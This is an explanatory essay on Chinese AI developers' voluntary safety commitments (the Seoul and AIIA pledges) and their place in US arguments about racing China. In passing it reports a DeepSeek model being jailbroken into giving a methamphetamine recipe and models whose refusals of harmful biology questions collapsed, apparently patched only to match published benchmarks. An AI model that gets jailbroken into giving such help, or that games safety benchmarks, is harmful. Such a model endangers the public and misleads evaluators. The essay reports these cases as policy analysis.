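# Chinese AI developers' voluntary safety commitments in the argument over competition with China

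## What did Chinese developers promise in 2024?

In 2024 seventeen Chinese technology companies made public promises about the safety of the artificial intelligence they develop. The first was the Beijing company Zhipu, which signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) at an international summit in Seoul in May, along with OpenAI, Google and thirteen others. In December Zhipu and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, under China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (the AIIA commitments). Both sets of commitments are voluntary, and neither sets a penalty for companies that break them.

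The promises bear on a dispute in the United States over whether American developers should accept limits on their work for the sake of safety. Opponents of such limits often point to China, and their case, the competition argument, rests on three premises:

1. Restraint slows American developers down.
2. Chinese developers would not match it.
3. A Chinese lead in AI would be worse than the risk that restraint avoids.

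Anyone who accepts all three premises will conclude that American restraint would give up a lead without making AI meaningfully safer. This view is common in both American parties. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said she wanted to win, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which criticises the same view, explains that it implies refusing rules and voluntary limits at home and trying to slow the competitor abroad. It also quotes a proponent who holds the third premise in its strongest form, ranking Chinese dominance as the greatest single risk of AI.

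The Chinese promises bear only on the second premise. They don't affect how many weeks of delay or cancelled releases a safety test causes for an American developer. Nor do they settle whether a Chinese lead would be worse than an AI accident. Defenders of the third premise mostly fear the power that dominance would give the Chinese state. A more careful Chinese leader would do little to ease that fear, because a well-tested model would be at least as useful to the state as a badly tested one.

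The second premise is a prediction about conduct, and it is harder to maintain about companies that have signed commitments to the restraint in question. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, like a country trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. That may be right, but it is of limited help here, because a developer that is not racing can still skip safety tests because its customers do not pay for them. It matters more whether Chinese companies promised the same kind of restraint that Americans are arguing about, which depends on the wording of their commitments.

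### Zhipu, and some terms

Zhipu makes the GLM family of language models. It uses the name Z.ai abroad (China Daily, *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy*, 2026). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, listed Tencent, Xiaomi and companies in the Alibaba group among Zhipu's backers. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, ranked Zhipu third in China by share of the business market for language models. His article is also the fullest early comparison of the two pledges. Jiang (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*, described the company as putting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, ahead of quick profits.

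Zhipu releases models with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters, run the model and alter it. In *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, Popa (2026) reported that the founder, Tang Jie, believes security comes from openness and not from barriers. But once the weights are out, the developer can no longer enforce its safeguards or recall the model. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) is a research report on AI safety governance from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state think tank that leads the industry alliance's work. It concedes that simple back-end protections are hard to apply to open-source models, because the harm arises somewhere along a complicated chain of later users. Developers therefore have to fulfil any safety promise about such a model before they release it.

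The terms "safety framework" and "risk threshold" come from the practice of American and British developers. A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it considers intolerable, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. That level is called a risk threshold. For example, a developer might set a threshold at the point where a model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and promise not to release such a model without safeguards that block that help.

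### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Nine of the sixteen original signers were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has a preamble and eight numbered clauses and is available in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents.

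The only deadline is in the preamble, where signers promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. They also kept the right to change their approach as the science develops, if they announce the change and explain why.

Under clause I, signers agree to assess the risks of their models across the whole life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They are to consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, where appropriate, the results of outside evaluators.

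Under Clause II, each company sets out the threshold at which a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, would be intolerable, and monitors how close its models come to it. The company explains how it chose the threshold and gives specific examples of intolerable situations. Companies may define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or setting of use, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. They take advice from "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they are headquartered, which for Zhipu is China.

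In clause III, the companies promise to explain how they will keep risk within the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or securing unreleased weights. In clause IV, they promise to describe in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and to continue development and deployment only if they judge that the remaining risk will stay below it. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the closest either pledge comes to the restraint at issue in the competition argument.

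The remaining clauses support these four. Companies promise to invest in better assessment methods (clause V), assign staff, responsibilities and resources (clause VI), and publish how they are carrying out all of this (clause VII). They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but should still share them with trusted actors such as their home governments. They also promise to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking the risks and the company's adherence to its own framework (clause VIII).

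Apart from the numbered clauses, the signers affirmed a list of existing good practices. The main one is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it could do harm. The companies accepted both internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats". They also agreed to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly what their models can and cannot do.

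Two features of the drafting weaken these promises. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them, so one that sets them high enough will never have to stop. The promises also cover only frontier AI, which the text defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A developer whose best model trails the leaders could say in good faith that it has no frontier model yet, so the promises don't apply to it. That excuse is more useful to a Chinese signer than to OpenAI, but it was already becoming less plausible by January 2025, when Singer judged that Chinese companies were clearly producing models at the frontier, especially open ones.

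Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in May. According to Singer, the organisers had approached others before the summit, and he did not think their absence necessarily meant a lack of interest. On the summit's last day, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work toward shared risk thresholds. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), by the law firm Freshfields, notes that China was not among them. Zhipu had promised to set thresholds, with its government's advice where appropriate, but the government had not joined the talks on what such thresholds should be.

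Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, gave a statement for the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). He said that AGI could transform many aspects of people's lives and that this brought a "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". He called it imperative to prioritize robust safety measures that align AI systems with human values and ethical standards. He did not mention thresholds or the promise to stop, or say what Zhipu would publish or when. Such press statements are rarely specific, and several American executives were just as general. However, OpenAI's Anna Makanju could point to a framework that her company had adopted the year before.

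The UK government's official page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records one later group of signers, added on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. MLex identified them as the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. MiniMax develops language models that also handle other media, as well as chatbots that play characters. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open-source language models. The additions brought the total to twenty signers, three of them Chinese. MiniMax and 01.AI joined days before the deadline for publishing a framework. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reported later that year that none of the three Chinese signers had fulfilled the commitments.

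### The AIIA commitments

The domestic pledge dates from December 2024, but sources differ on the day. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), which has the full English wording, gives 1 December, perhaps as a placeholder for the month. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, gives 24 December.

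The companies begin the pledge by describing it as industry self-regulation and a code of conduct, "subject to the oversight of all stakeholders", and then make six commitments.

Under Commitment I, each company promises to name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a specialist team to assess risks, and manage risk throughout development and deployment. The companies also promise to "define realistic safety risk baselines" and adopt "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", two phrases that matter for the comparison with Seoul.

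In Commitment II, companies promise to have specialists red-team each model before its release and before each update. For large models, they give priority to checking general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The emphasis is on whether a model is dependable where customers will use it. Singer wrote that under both pledges companies promise red-teaming to identify severe threats, but the AIIA wording does not mention such threats.

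Commitment III covers data security. Signers promise to guard against data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt material in a model's training data. They also promise to encrypt operational data, control access to it, and keep models from leaking business secrets or users' files. Under commitment IV, they promise to protect hardware and software through regular penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), an emergency procedure with clear responsibilities, and improvements after each incident.

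In commitment V, the companies promise to disclose their safety measures and to tell the public about a model's capabilities, areas of application, limits and possible risks. They can disclose the risks in model documentation or service agreements. Commitment VI covers research into newer uses of AI and gives two examples, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and embodied intelligence (chiefly robots). The companies promise to look for bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in such systems and to share what they find.

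The signers appear in AGORA's copy under their legal names, several of which are hard to recognise in translation. Under their usual names they are:

- the language-model start-ups Zhipu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI;
- the large technology groups Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, along with Ant Group and ByteDance's subsidiary Volcano Engine;
- the older AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm;
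- the security company 360, China Mobile, and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

The domestic pledge lists Zhipu as Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology. After more companies joined the Seoul list in February 2025, three had signed both pledges: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model startled American investors in January 2025, signed only the domestic one. Moonshot is on neither list, though Singer named it alongside DeepSeek as the maker of a reasoning model to rival one of OpenAI's.

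A revised version came out in Shanghai in July 2025 as the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found the first five commitments unchanged from the original. The sixth adds a promise to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk scenarios, which the framework doesn't define, and drops the references to agents and robots. A seventh, on international cooperation, is new. Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE also signed, bringing the total to 22. Accounts differ on DeepSeek. AI Frontiers reported that it was conspicuously absent from the second round, but Concordia AI found all seventeen original signers, including DeepSeek, on the alliance's website. CAICT also counts 22 signers, which matches the website.

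### How the two texts differ

| | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 May 2024 | December 2024 |
| Original signers | 16 companies, one Chinese | 17 companies, all Chinese |
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models generally, with added tests for large ones |
| Red-teaming | Yes, internal and external, for severe and novel threats | Yes, by specialists, before each release or update |
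| Transparency | Yes, on capabilities, limits and how the company keeps its commitments | Yes, on capabilities, limits, risks and safety measures |
| Risk thresholds | Yes, with reasons and examples | No, only "safety risk baselines" |
| Promise to stop | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | No |
| Published safety framework | Yes, by the Paris summit | No |
| Open-source projects | No specific line | "Appropriate safety measures" |
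| Data and infrastructure | Security for unreleased weights | Two full commitments |

Singer found that some passages in the Chinese commitments were identical to those in the Seoul commitments, and concluded that the Chinese drafters had probably used Seoul as their model. If so, they left out the thresholds and the promise to stop. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive at a time when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI and would not repeat its earlier crackdown on technology companies. This explanation is plausible, but it is conjecture. Concordia AI describes the difference more mildly, as one of emphasis.

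The "safety risk baselines" are the closest thing to a threshold in the AIIA text, and the Chinese wording does not make them any more like one. Where the English has "realistic", the Chinese phrase in the 2025 version (符合实际需求) means that the baselines should fit actual needs. The text does not specify whose needs, how severe a risk the baselines should capture, or what a company does when a model fails to meet them. A company could satisfy the phrase with an internal quality standard.

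The omission may reflect how CAICT, the alliance's lead institution, sees such pledges. In a January 2026 report, CAICT wrote that the Seoul signers had promised to develop AI responsibly and to complete specified tests before release. It left out the risk thresholds and the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks can't be kept below them.

On open-source projects, the AIIA commitments are stronger than the Seoul ones, at least on paper. The Seoul signers promised to protect unreleased weights but made no specific promise about weights they chose to release. Released weights are the more pressing issue for Chinese developers, whose open models compete well abroad. Yet the AIIA text covers open-source projects in only half a sentence and lets each company decide which measures are "appropriate". Clause IV of the Seoul text arguably goes further, since its promise not to deploy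 a dangerous model also covers publishing that model's weights.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

The Chinese title of the domestic pledge contains *anquan* (安全), an everyday word that covers both safety and security. In English, safety usually refers to preventing harm that a system might cause, while security refers to protecting the system from attackers. Translators choose between the two according to context. For example, *anquan* appears twice in the Chinese title of a national standard for generative AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, renders it once as part of "cybersecurity" and once as "safety" in its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*.

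The pledge's own English translations are also inconsistent. Commitment I refers to "safety teams" in the December 2024 text and "security and safety teams" in the July 2025 text, although Concordia AI found no change of substance in that commitment. The same Chinese word is translated as "safety" in commitment II, on testing models, and as "security" in commitments III and IV, on data and infrastructure. Much of the pledge concerns conventional information security, though a foreign reader who sees the heading "AI Safety Commitments" will probably think of engineered pathogens or systems that escape human control.

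The word also has a political sense. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released in March 2025 in the name of AI safety. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly, and guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity, head the list. Ten of the seventeen signers helped draft these standards. When the project's researcher asked Zhipu's GLM-4.5 about democratisation in Taiwan, the reply was that no such process existed. On this reading, the signers understood *anquan* as putting the Party's political security first.

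The inference is reasonable but indirect, because it relies on documents other than the pledge. The six commitments don't mention socialist values or forbidden opinions, and the "uncontrollable elements" of commitment VI are hard to explain as censorship. China Media Project itself reports that Matt Sheehan, also of the Carnegie Endowment, disagrees and thinks official uses of the term have begun to include the dangers that worry researchers abroad. According to Concordia AI, Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned at the July 2025 launch of the revised pledge that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, which gives Sheehan's view some support.

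The word probably carries all three senses, and that breadth makes the pledge easy to keep. A company could encrypt its data, test its servers, filter what its chatbot says about Taiwan and publish a page on its model's limits. It could then honestly claim to have honoured most of the AIIA commitments without ever checking whether the model helps anyone make a weapon. The Seoul signers have less room, because they must name severe risks, define when those risks become intolerable and give examples. The three Chinese signatures on the Seoul text are therefore stronger evidence against the second premise than the fourteen that appear only on the domestic one.

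## How do arguments from competition with China treat these promises?

Americans who cite competition with China to argue against restraint have mostly left out Chinese developers' promises. The clearest reference is a single sentence by Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Advocates who do not mention the pledges may never have heard of them or may think them irrelevant to the rule under debate, so their silence should not be read as dismissal. Still, what they say about China suggests three objections: that nobody can enforce the promises, that the Communist Party can override any company that made them, and that such pledges are diplomacy meant to slow the United States.

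### Statements that leave the promises out

David Sacks, a technology investor, was President Trump's AI czar and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. He has continued to warn about the effects of regulation even as his estimate of the American lead over China has grown. While he was AI czar, Alper reported for Reuters, he put China three to six months behind and warned that too much regulation could damage American innovation. In June 2026 he told Fox Business, in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, that the lead was six to nine months. He still thought the United States could lose the race if it created an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

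A month later the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding. Sacks responded that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down". He did not mention any Chinese safety promise in the remarks Axios quoted in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

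Sacks had no particular reason to bring up the pledges. Moonshot signed neither, so it did not break its word with Kimi K3. Sacks was also objecting to binding rules, including a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to global revenue. Zhipu and the other Chinese signers never promised to submit to anything like that. Even if they kept the Seoul commitments perfectly, Sacks could still say that China does not match the rules he opposes.

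China already requires approval before an AI model's release, although Axios read his post as a warning about approval gates that Beijing would never accept. According to China Media Project, a developer must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration and pass its standards before launching it legally. Those standards are no substitute for testing whether a model helps people make weapons.

Sacks is also open to some understandings with Beijing. He called himself a China hawk in an October 2025 interview, according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). But before one of Trump's trips to China, he predicted that the two countries could agree on some things, according to Fox Business's *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*.

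OpenAI's silence is harder to explain, because the company signed the Seoul commitments alongside Zhipu. In March 2025 it sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan, signed by Christopher Lehane, its vice president for global affairs. Lehane (2025) wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. He described DeepSeek as state-controlled, warned that the Party could compel the company to alter its models to cause harm, and complained that those models more readily explain how to commit identity fraud. He mentioned neither the AIIA commitments, which DeepSeek had signed three months earlier, nor OpenAI's own Seoul promises. He proposed that American companies work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional" basis and receive protection from state laws.

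Vice President JD Vance spoke at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, the deadline for the Seoul signers to publish their safety frameworks. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Most of his complaints about regulation concerned Europe. He also accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for military and surveillance purposes, according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He did not explicitly refer to China, as NBC News noted in *Vance warns against 'tightening the screws' on AI in rebuff of Europe*, and so took no position on its companies' promises.

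In a 2023 essay, written before either pledge existed, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the line. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, Swanson (2026) argued that two new open models from China should jolt Americans out of their fears about AI.

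News coverage can also leave out these commitments. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 drew attention for matching leading American models at tasks that AI agents carry out on their own. Axios discussed the release alongside Washington's arguments over safety in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, but did not mention that Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments.

The competition argument is therefore incomplete. Anyone who predicts that Chinese developers will not match a restraint should explain why three of them agreed to it in writing. There may be a good explanation, and Remler's evidence provides part of one.

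### The CNAS report

Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that Chinese AI threatens American national security. He writes that several Chinese developers signed international commitments to limit the use of their systems for biological weapons, but in practice put in place "few if any safeguards". He doesn't name the commitments or the companies. He probably means the Seoul commitments, which had three Chinese signers by then. His description doesn't quite fit them, because each signer decides for itself which severe risks to test for.

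Remler accuses the companies of breaking their promises. This is more damaging than saying that nobody could make them keep those promises, but it needs evidence. He says that no Chinese technical paper mentions testing for biological risks, whereas American developers cover the subject widely. His note cites documents on two models, Zhipu's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The GLM-5 example counts against Zhipu, which released that model with open weights in February 2026. Moonshot had made no pledge, and two models are weak evidence for a claim about every Chinese developer.

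His test results are more striking. They come from a benchmark of harmful biological questions, on which a careful model should refuse to answer. As developers moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, the refusal rates collapsed:

| Developer | Refusals before | Refusals after | Pledges signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 98% | 6% | AIIA |
| ByteDance | 96% | 7% | AIIA, through a subsidiary |
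| MiniMax | 34% | under 1% | AIIA and Seoul |

Remler reports that the rates recovered only after public benchmarks showed that they had fallen. He infers that developers were patching their models to match published scores instead of building safety in.

The figures support a charge of negligence, but they are hard to reconcile with "few if any safeguards". A model that refuses 98 percent of harmful questions has a safeguard, and Remler notes high refusal rates for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. Moonshot did well without signing any pledge, while MiniMax did worst despite signing both. On this small sample, whether a developer signed is a poor guide to how its model behaves. Refusals are also weak protection in an open model, because users can train them away at little cost.

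Remler provides evidence for the competition argument but does not fully accept it. He objects that the Western focus on American models has let Chinese developers escape scrutiny. But his six recommendations are mainly for the US government to test Chinese models faster and share the results, and none would loosen the rules on American developers. He also thinks "winning the AI race" is a poor policy goal. In his view, a Chinese model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous whether or not an American model is better. If he is right, an American company that skips its own tests to stay ahead does little to reduce the danger from China.

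### Can anyone enforce them?

None of these advocates explicitly argues that the promises are cosmetic because nobody can enforce them, but points that would support this argument are easy to find. Lehane wrote that American state laws are easier to enforce against domestic companies than against Chinese ones, and Axios noted that American regulators cannot directly control a Chinese lab's release of open weights. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. A pledge without inspections or penalties gives little such confidence, since an American company that held back a model because Zhipu had promised to do the same would be relying on Zhipu's word.

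The same reasoning also undermines American promises. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the same Seoul text as Zhipu, and it sets no penalties for any of them. AI Frontiers described compliance with it as patchy worldwide. If promises that nobody can enforce are worthless, Beijing has no reason to believe the American ones, and the voluntary scheme that Lehane proposed to the White House is no better than the AIIA pledge. Opponents of regulation therefore cannot easily argue that voluntary commitments are enough for American companies but meaningless for Chinese ones.

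A defender of the objection can answer that American companies work under more scrutiny. Remler points out that they publish extensive documentation, submit to third-party testing and operate under the rule of law. This difference justifies giving a Chinese promise less weight, though still some, until outsiders can check it. The recovery in refusal rates suggests that exposure has some effect on Chinese companies, although they may have repaired only what the benchmark measured.

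A lack of enforcement is also an odd reason for America to drop restraint. Someone who thinks voluntary promises are too weak has at least as much reason to want stronger ones as to give up on them. Wagman starts from mutual distrust, yet proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

### Can the Party override them?

Remler and Lehane both hold that the Chinese state can make companies serve its purposes, though neither applies the point to the safety promises. Remler cites the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and military-civil fusion, the policy of making commercial advances available to the army. He says that practical friction slows this down, but that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political space to refuse the Party. If he is right, Zhipu's promise not to deploy a dangerous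 model would last only as long as the Party wanted it to.

It is hard to dispute that the Chinese government can make a company abandon its safety tests. But a government with that power can also make the company carry them out, which conflicts with the claim that nobody can enforce the promises. Someone who makes both objections has to add that the Party could enforce the promises but will not. That is a prediction about what Chinese leaders want, and the National Intelligence Law does not settle it.

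Over the past four years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese regulators have already built a system of mandatory registration and testing for AI without dramatically slowing innovation. Remler describes much the same system and sees it as a tool of political control. Both descriptions can be true. A regulator that can delay a chatbot because of its answers about Taiwan could also delay one because of its knowledge of viruses, if officials chose to add that test.

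Alex Colville, a researcher at China Media Project, also writes about the Party's influence, but unlike the competition advocates he discusses the December 2024 pledge by name. He calls it an example of "imagined convergence", in response to Singer, who saw in it a surprising consensus on safeguards among leading developers in both countries. Colville asked several Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and responded that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Colville thinks these answers show what safety means under Party rule. They are equally evidence that Chinese companies build what the state requires into their models, and a government that wanted biological safeguards would need companies to do that. Colville wants foreigners to keep talking to Chinese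 scientists, without being naive, and does not argue for a race.

Chinese leaders may not want such safeguards very much. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) conceded that motivation to address catastrophic risks might be limited in China, as elsewhere, because leaders' immediate priority is economic growth through AI. In July 2026, employees of leading American AI companies asked Washington to help pace the race. That month Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, saw no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. By December, though, Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thought that safety was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat as a minor concern.

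The objection is most persuasive when applied to uses that outsiders cannot see. A company might keep a dangerous model off the market, as it promised, and still give it to the army or the security services. Customers abroad would be safer, but the promise would do nothing for people who mainly fear the power of the Chinese state.

### Are they meant to slow the United States?

No one clearly argues that China arranged these pledges to slow American developers. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) comes closest. It describes a Chinese diplomatic offensive in which a vice minister promoted United Nations frameworks for AI, and two Chinese experts praised their country's contributions to safety at a Capitol Hill panel hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. Wong and Fedasiuk worry that a country that sets the standards gives its own companies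 an advantage. They object to government diplomacy aimed at writing the rules, which is different from a plan to trick a rival into stopping.

To show that a safety commitment was deceptive, a critic needs evidence that distinguishes it from a sincere but weak one. Missed deadlines and thin documentation aren't enough, because a company that meant well but underfunded its safety team would have the same record as one that never meant to comply. An instruction from officials to sign and then do nothing would be much better evidence, as would proof that a company told foreigners it had run tests it had cancelled.

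The known facts about the drafting are mild evidence against deception. If the aim was to lull the Americans, the obvious move was to copy the Seoul promise to stop and then ignore it, but the AIIA commitments omit that promise. The Chinese government also did not get its companies to sign the Seoul commitments as a group, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company that signed at first.

On the other hand, the alliance issued its pledge in English as well as Chinese, and the 2025 revision added a commitment to international cooperation, so the signers evidently wanted foreigners to notice. Similarly, the Carnegie Endowment judged in a 2025 assessment that the government backs the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that represents the country abroad, mainly because it wants a part in global discussions. A wish for this kind of standing could explain, without any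 plot against American developers, why companies make safety promises and then put little effort into them.

Chinese commentators make the same accusation against the United States. Geopolitechs reported in *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that some of them believe the United States seeks guardrails to constrain others when its own lead is small. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. Each side's suspicion rests largely on the fact that the other would benefit from its restraint, which is true of any proposal for mutual limits, whether or not it is sincere.

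### What remains of the competition argument

If the promises are sincere, the prediction that Chinese developers would not match American restraint is wrong, but only for some developers and one kind of restraint. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI would then intend to match an American company that tests a model for severe risks and holds it back if safeguards fail. The prediction still stands for other developers and for more demanding kinds of restraint. Moonshot signed nothing, most of the AIIA signers never promised to stop, and none of the signers agreed to a general slowdown or to an outside veto over releases. Sacks could therefore accept that every Chinese signer is sincere and still oppose an FDA for AI.

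If the promises are empty, the prediction gains support, but the argument also depends on American restraint doing serious harm. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus replies that China is closing the gap for reasons other than too much American regulation. The harm also depends heavily on the kind of restraint. Sacks estimated in June 2026 that the American lead was 26 to 39 weeks. Safety tests that delayed a release by four weeks, for example, would use up 10 to 15 percent of it. That delay would not grow with each new model if engineers kept working on the next one during testing, whereas the delay from a rule that slowed training itself would grow every year. Competition with China is therefore a much better argument against a general slowdown than against testing, even if no Chinese signer ever keeps its promises.

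If Chinese developers' promises are empty, American models are still no safer to release untested, because a model that helps someone build a weapon does the same harm whatever Zhipu has done. Doubts about voluntary pledges can also lead a politician who cares about competition to seek an agreement between governments. Senator Cantwell, for example, told the May 2025 hearing that she wanted America to win. In September 2026 she and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate formal guardrails with Xi Jinping for developing and testing frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

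## What do those who cite the promises claim for them?

Writers at the Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI are the main ones arguing that the promises show a Chinese willingness to accept restraint. Most of their claims are modest. They say that Chinese companies have accepted certain safeguards in writing and that this is worth building on, but they leave open whether the companies will keep their word. A reader who sees only the headlines or the number of signers could easily think they claim more.

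### A consensus on paper

Singer made the fullest argument in January 2025, writing that leading developers in both countries had quietly come to agree on the need for safeguards. His first piece of evidence was the similar and sometimes identical wording of the two pledges. His second was that the AIIA commitments added sixteen Chinese companies to the sixteen that had signed in Seoul, so most makers of powerful generative models had signed one pledge or the other.

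Singer thought more might follow, because China often launches a domestic version of an international idea, phrased in the Party's language, shortly before it joins the international one. In 2023, for example, it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led statement on the risks of frontier AI. The AIIA commitments could be a similar first step, especially since the industry ministry guides the alliance and earlier alliance pledges had foreshadowed regulation. Singer hoped more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit and publish safety frameworks alongside their Western counterparts. Companies could then put up "temporary scaffolding" until governments built something permanent, though he did not think voluntary promises could replace regulation.

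The coverage figure is correct, but it adds together two different promises. Only the sixteen companies on the Seoul list had promised thresholds or a point at which to stop. A signature is also weak evidence of a shared belief in safeguards. Singer's article has one piece of evidence about how a Chinese signer's model behaved, and it counts against such a belief. People had easily jailbroken an earlier DeepSeek model (tricked it into ignoring its safeguards), and it had reportedly given a user a recipe for methamphetamine.

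Only two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul list before the Paris summit, and neither was one of the large technology groups. Concordia AI judged that Paris had failed to produce concrete safety protocols like those of the two earlier summits. China signed the final statement there and the United States and Britain did not, so China was not the main obstacle. But the Chinese alliance still added no risk thresholds when it revised its own pledge that July.

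By October 2025 Singer was more cautious. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which he wrote with Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest for AI Frontiers, he still held that the AIIA commitments closely mirror the Seoul ones. But the article called frontier safety a "secondary priority" in China, behind AI development and economic growth. It treated compliance as a key indicator of Chinese concern, and none of the Chinese companies on the Seoul list had complied. It also warned against mistaking recent progress for a high level of concern or action. Its main subject, the China AI Safety and Development Association, had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website.

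Policy could also change again. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese AI policy has cycled between control and growth since 2017, depending on how China sees its technological strength and its economy. If so, a promise that suited the government in December 2024 is a weak guide to what companies will do a few years later.

### A small part of a larger case

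Concordia AI has followed the promises most closely. In early 2025 it called the AIIA commitments the "strongest collective position yet" on safety by Chinese industry. It also saw serious intent in the follow-up by CAICT, a think tank, which asked signers to report by 15 March on their safety teams and test data and referred them to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. That reading is fair, though the follow-up is better evidence of CAICT's intent than of the companies'. In the same passage, Concordia described both pledges as "inherently limited by their voluntary nature".

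Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, was similarly careful. It found that Chinese companies had shown they were willing to make public commitments, but that the details of implementation were unclear and would be a critical question for 2025. It did not claim that the companies were willing to hold back a product, which would be a much stronger claim.

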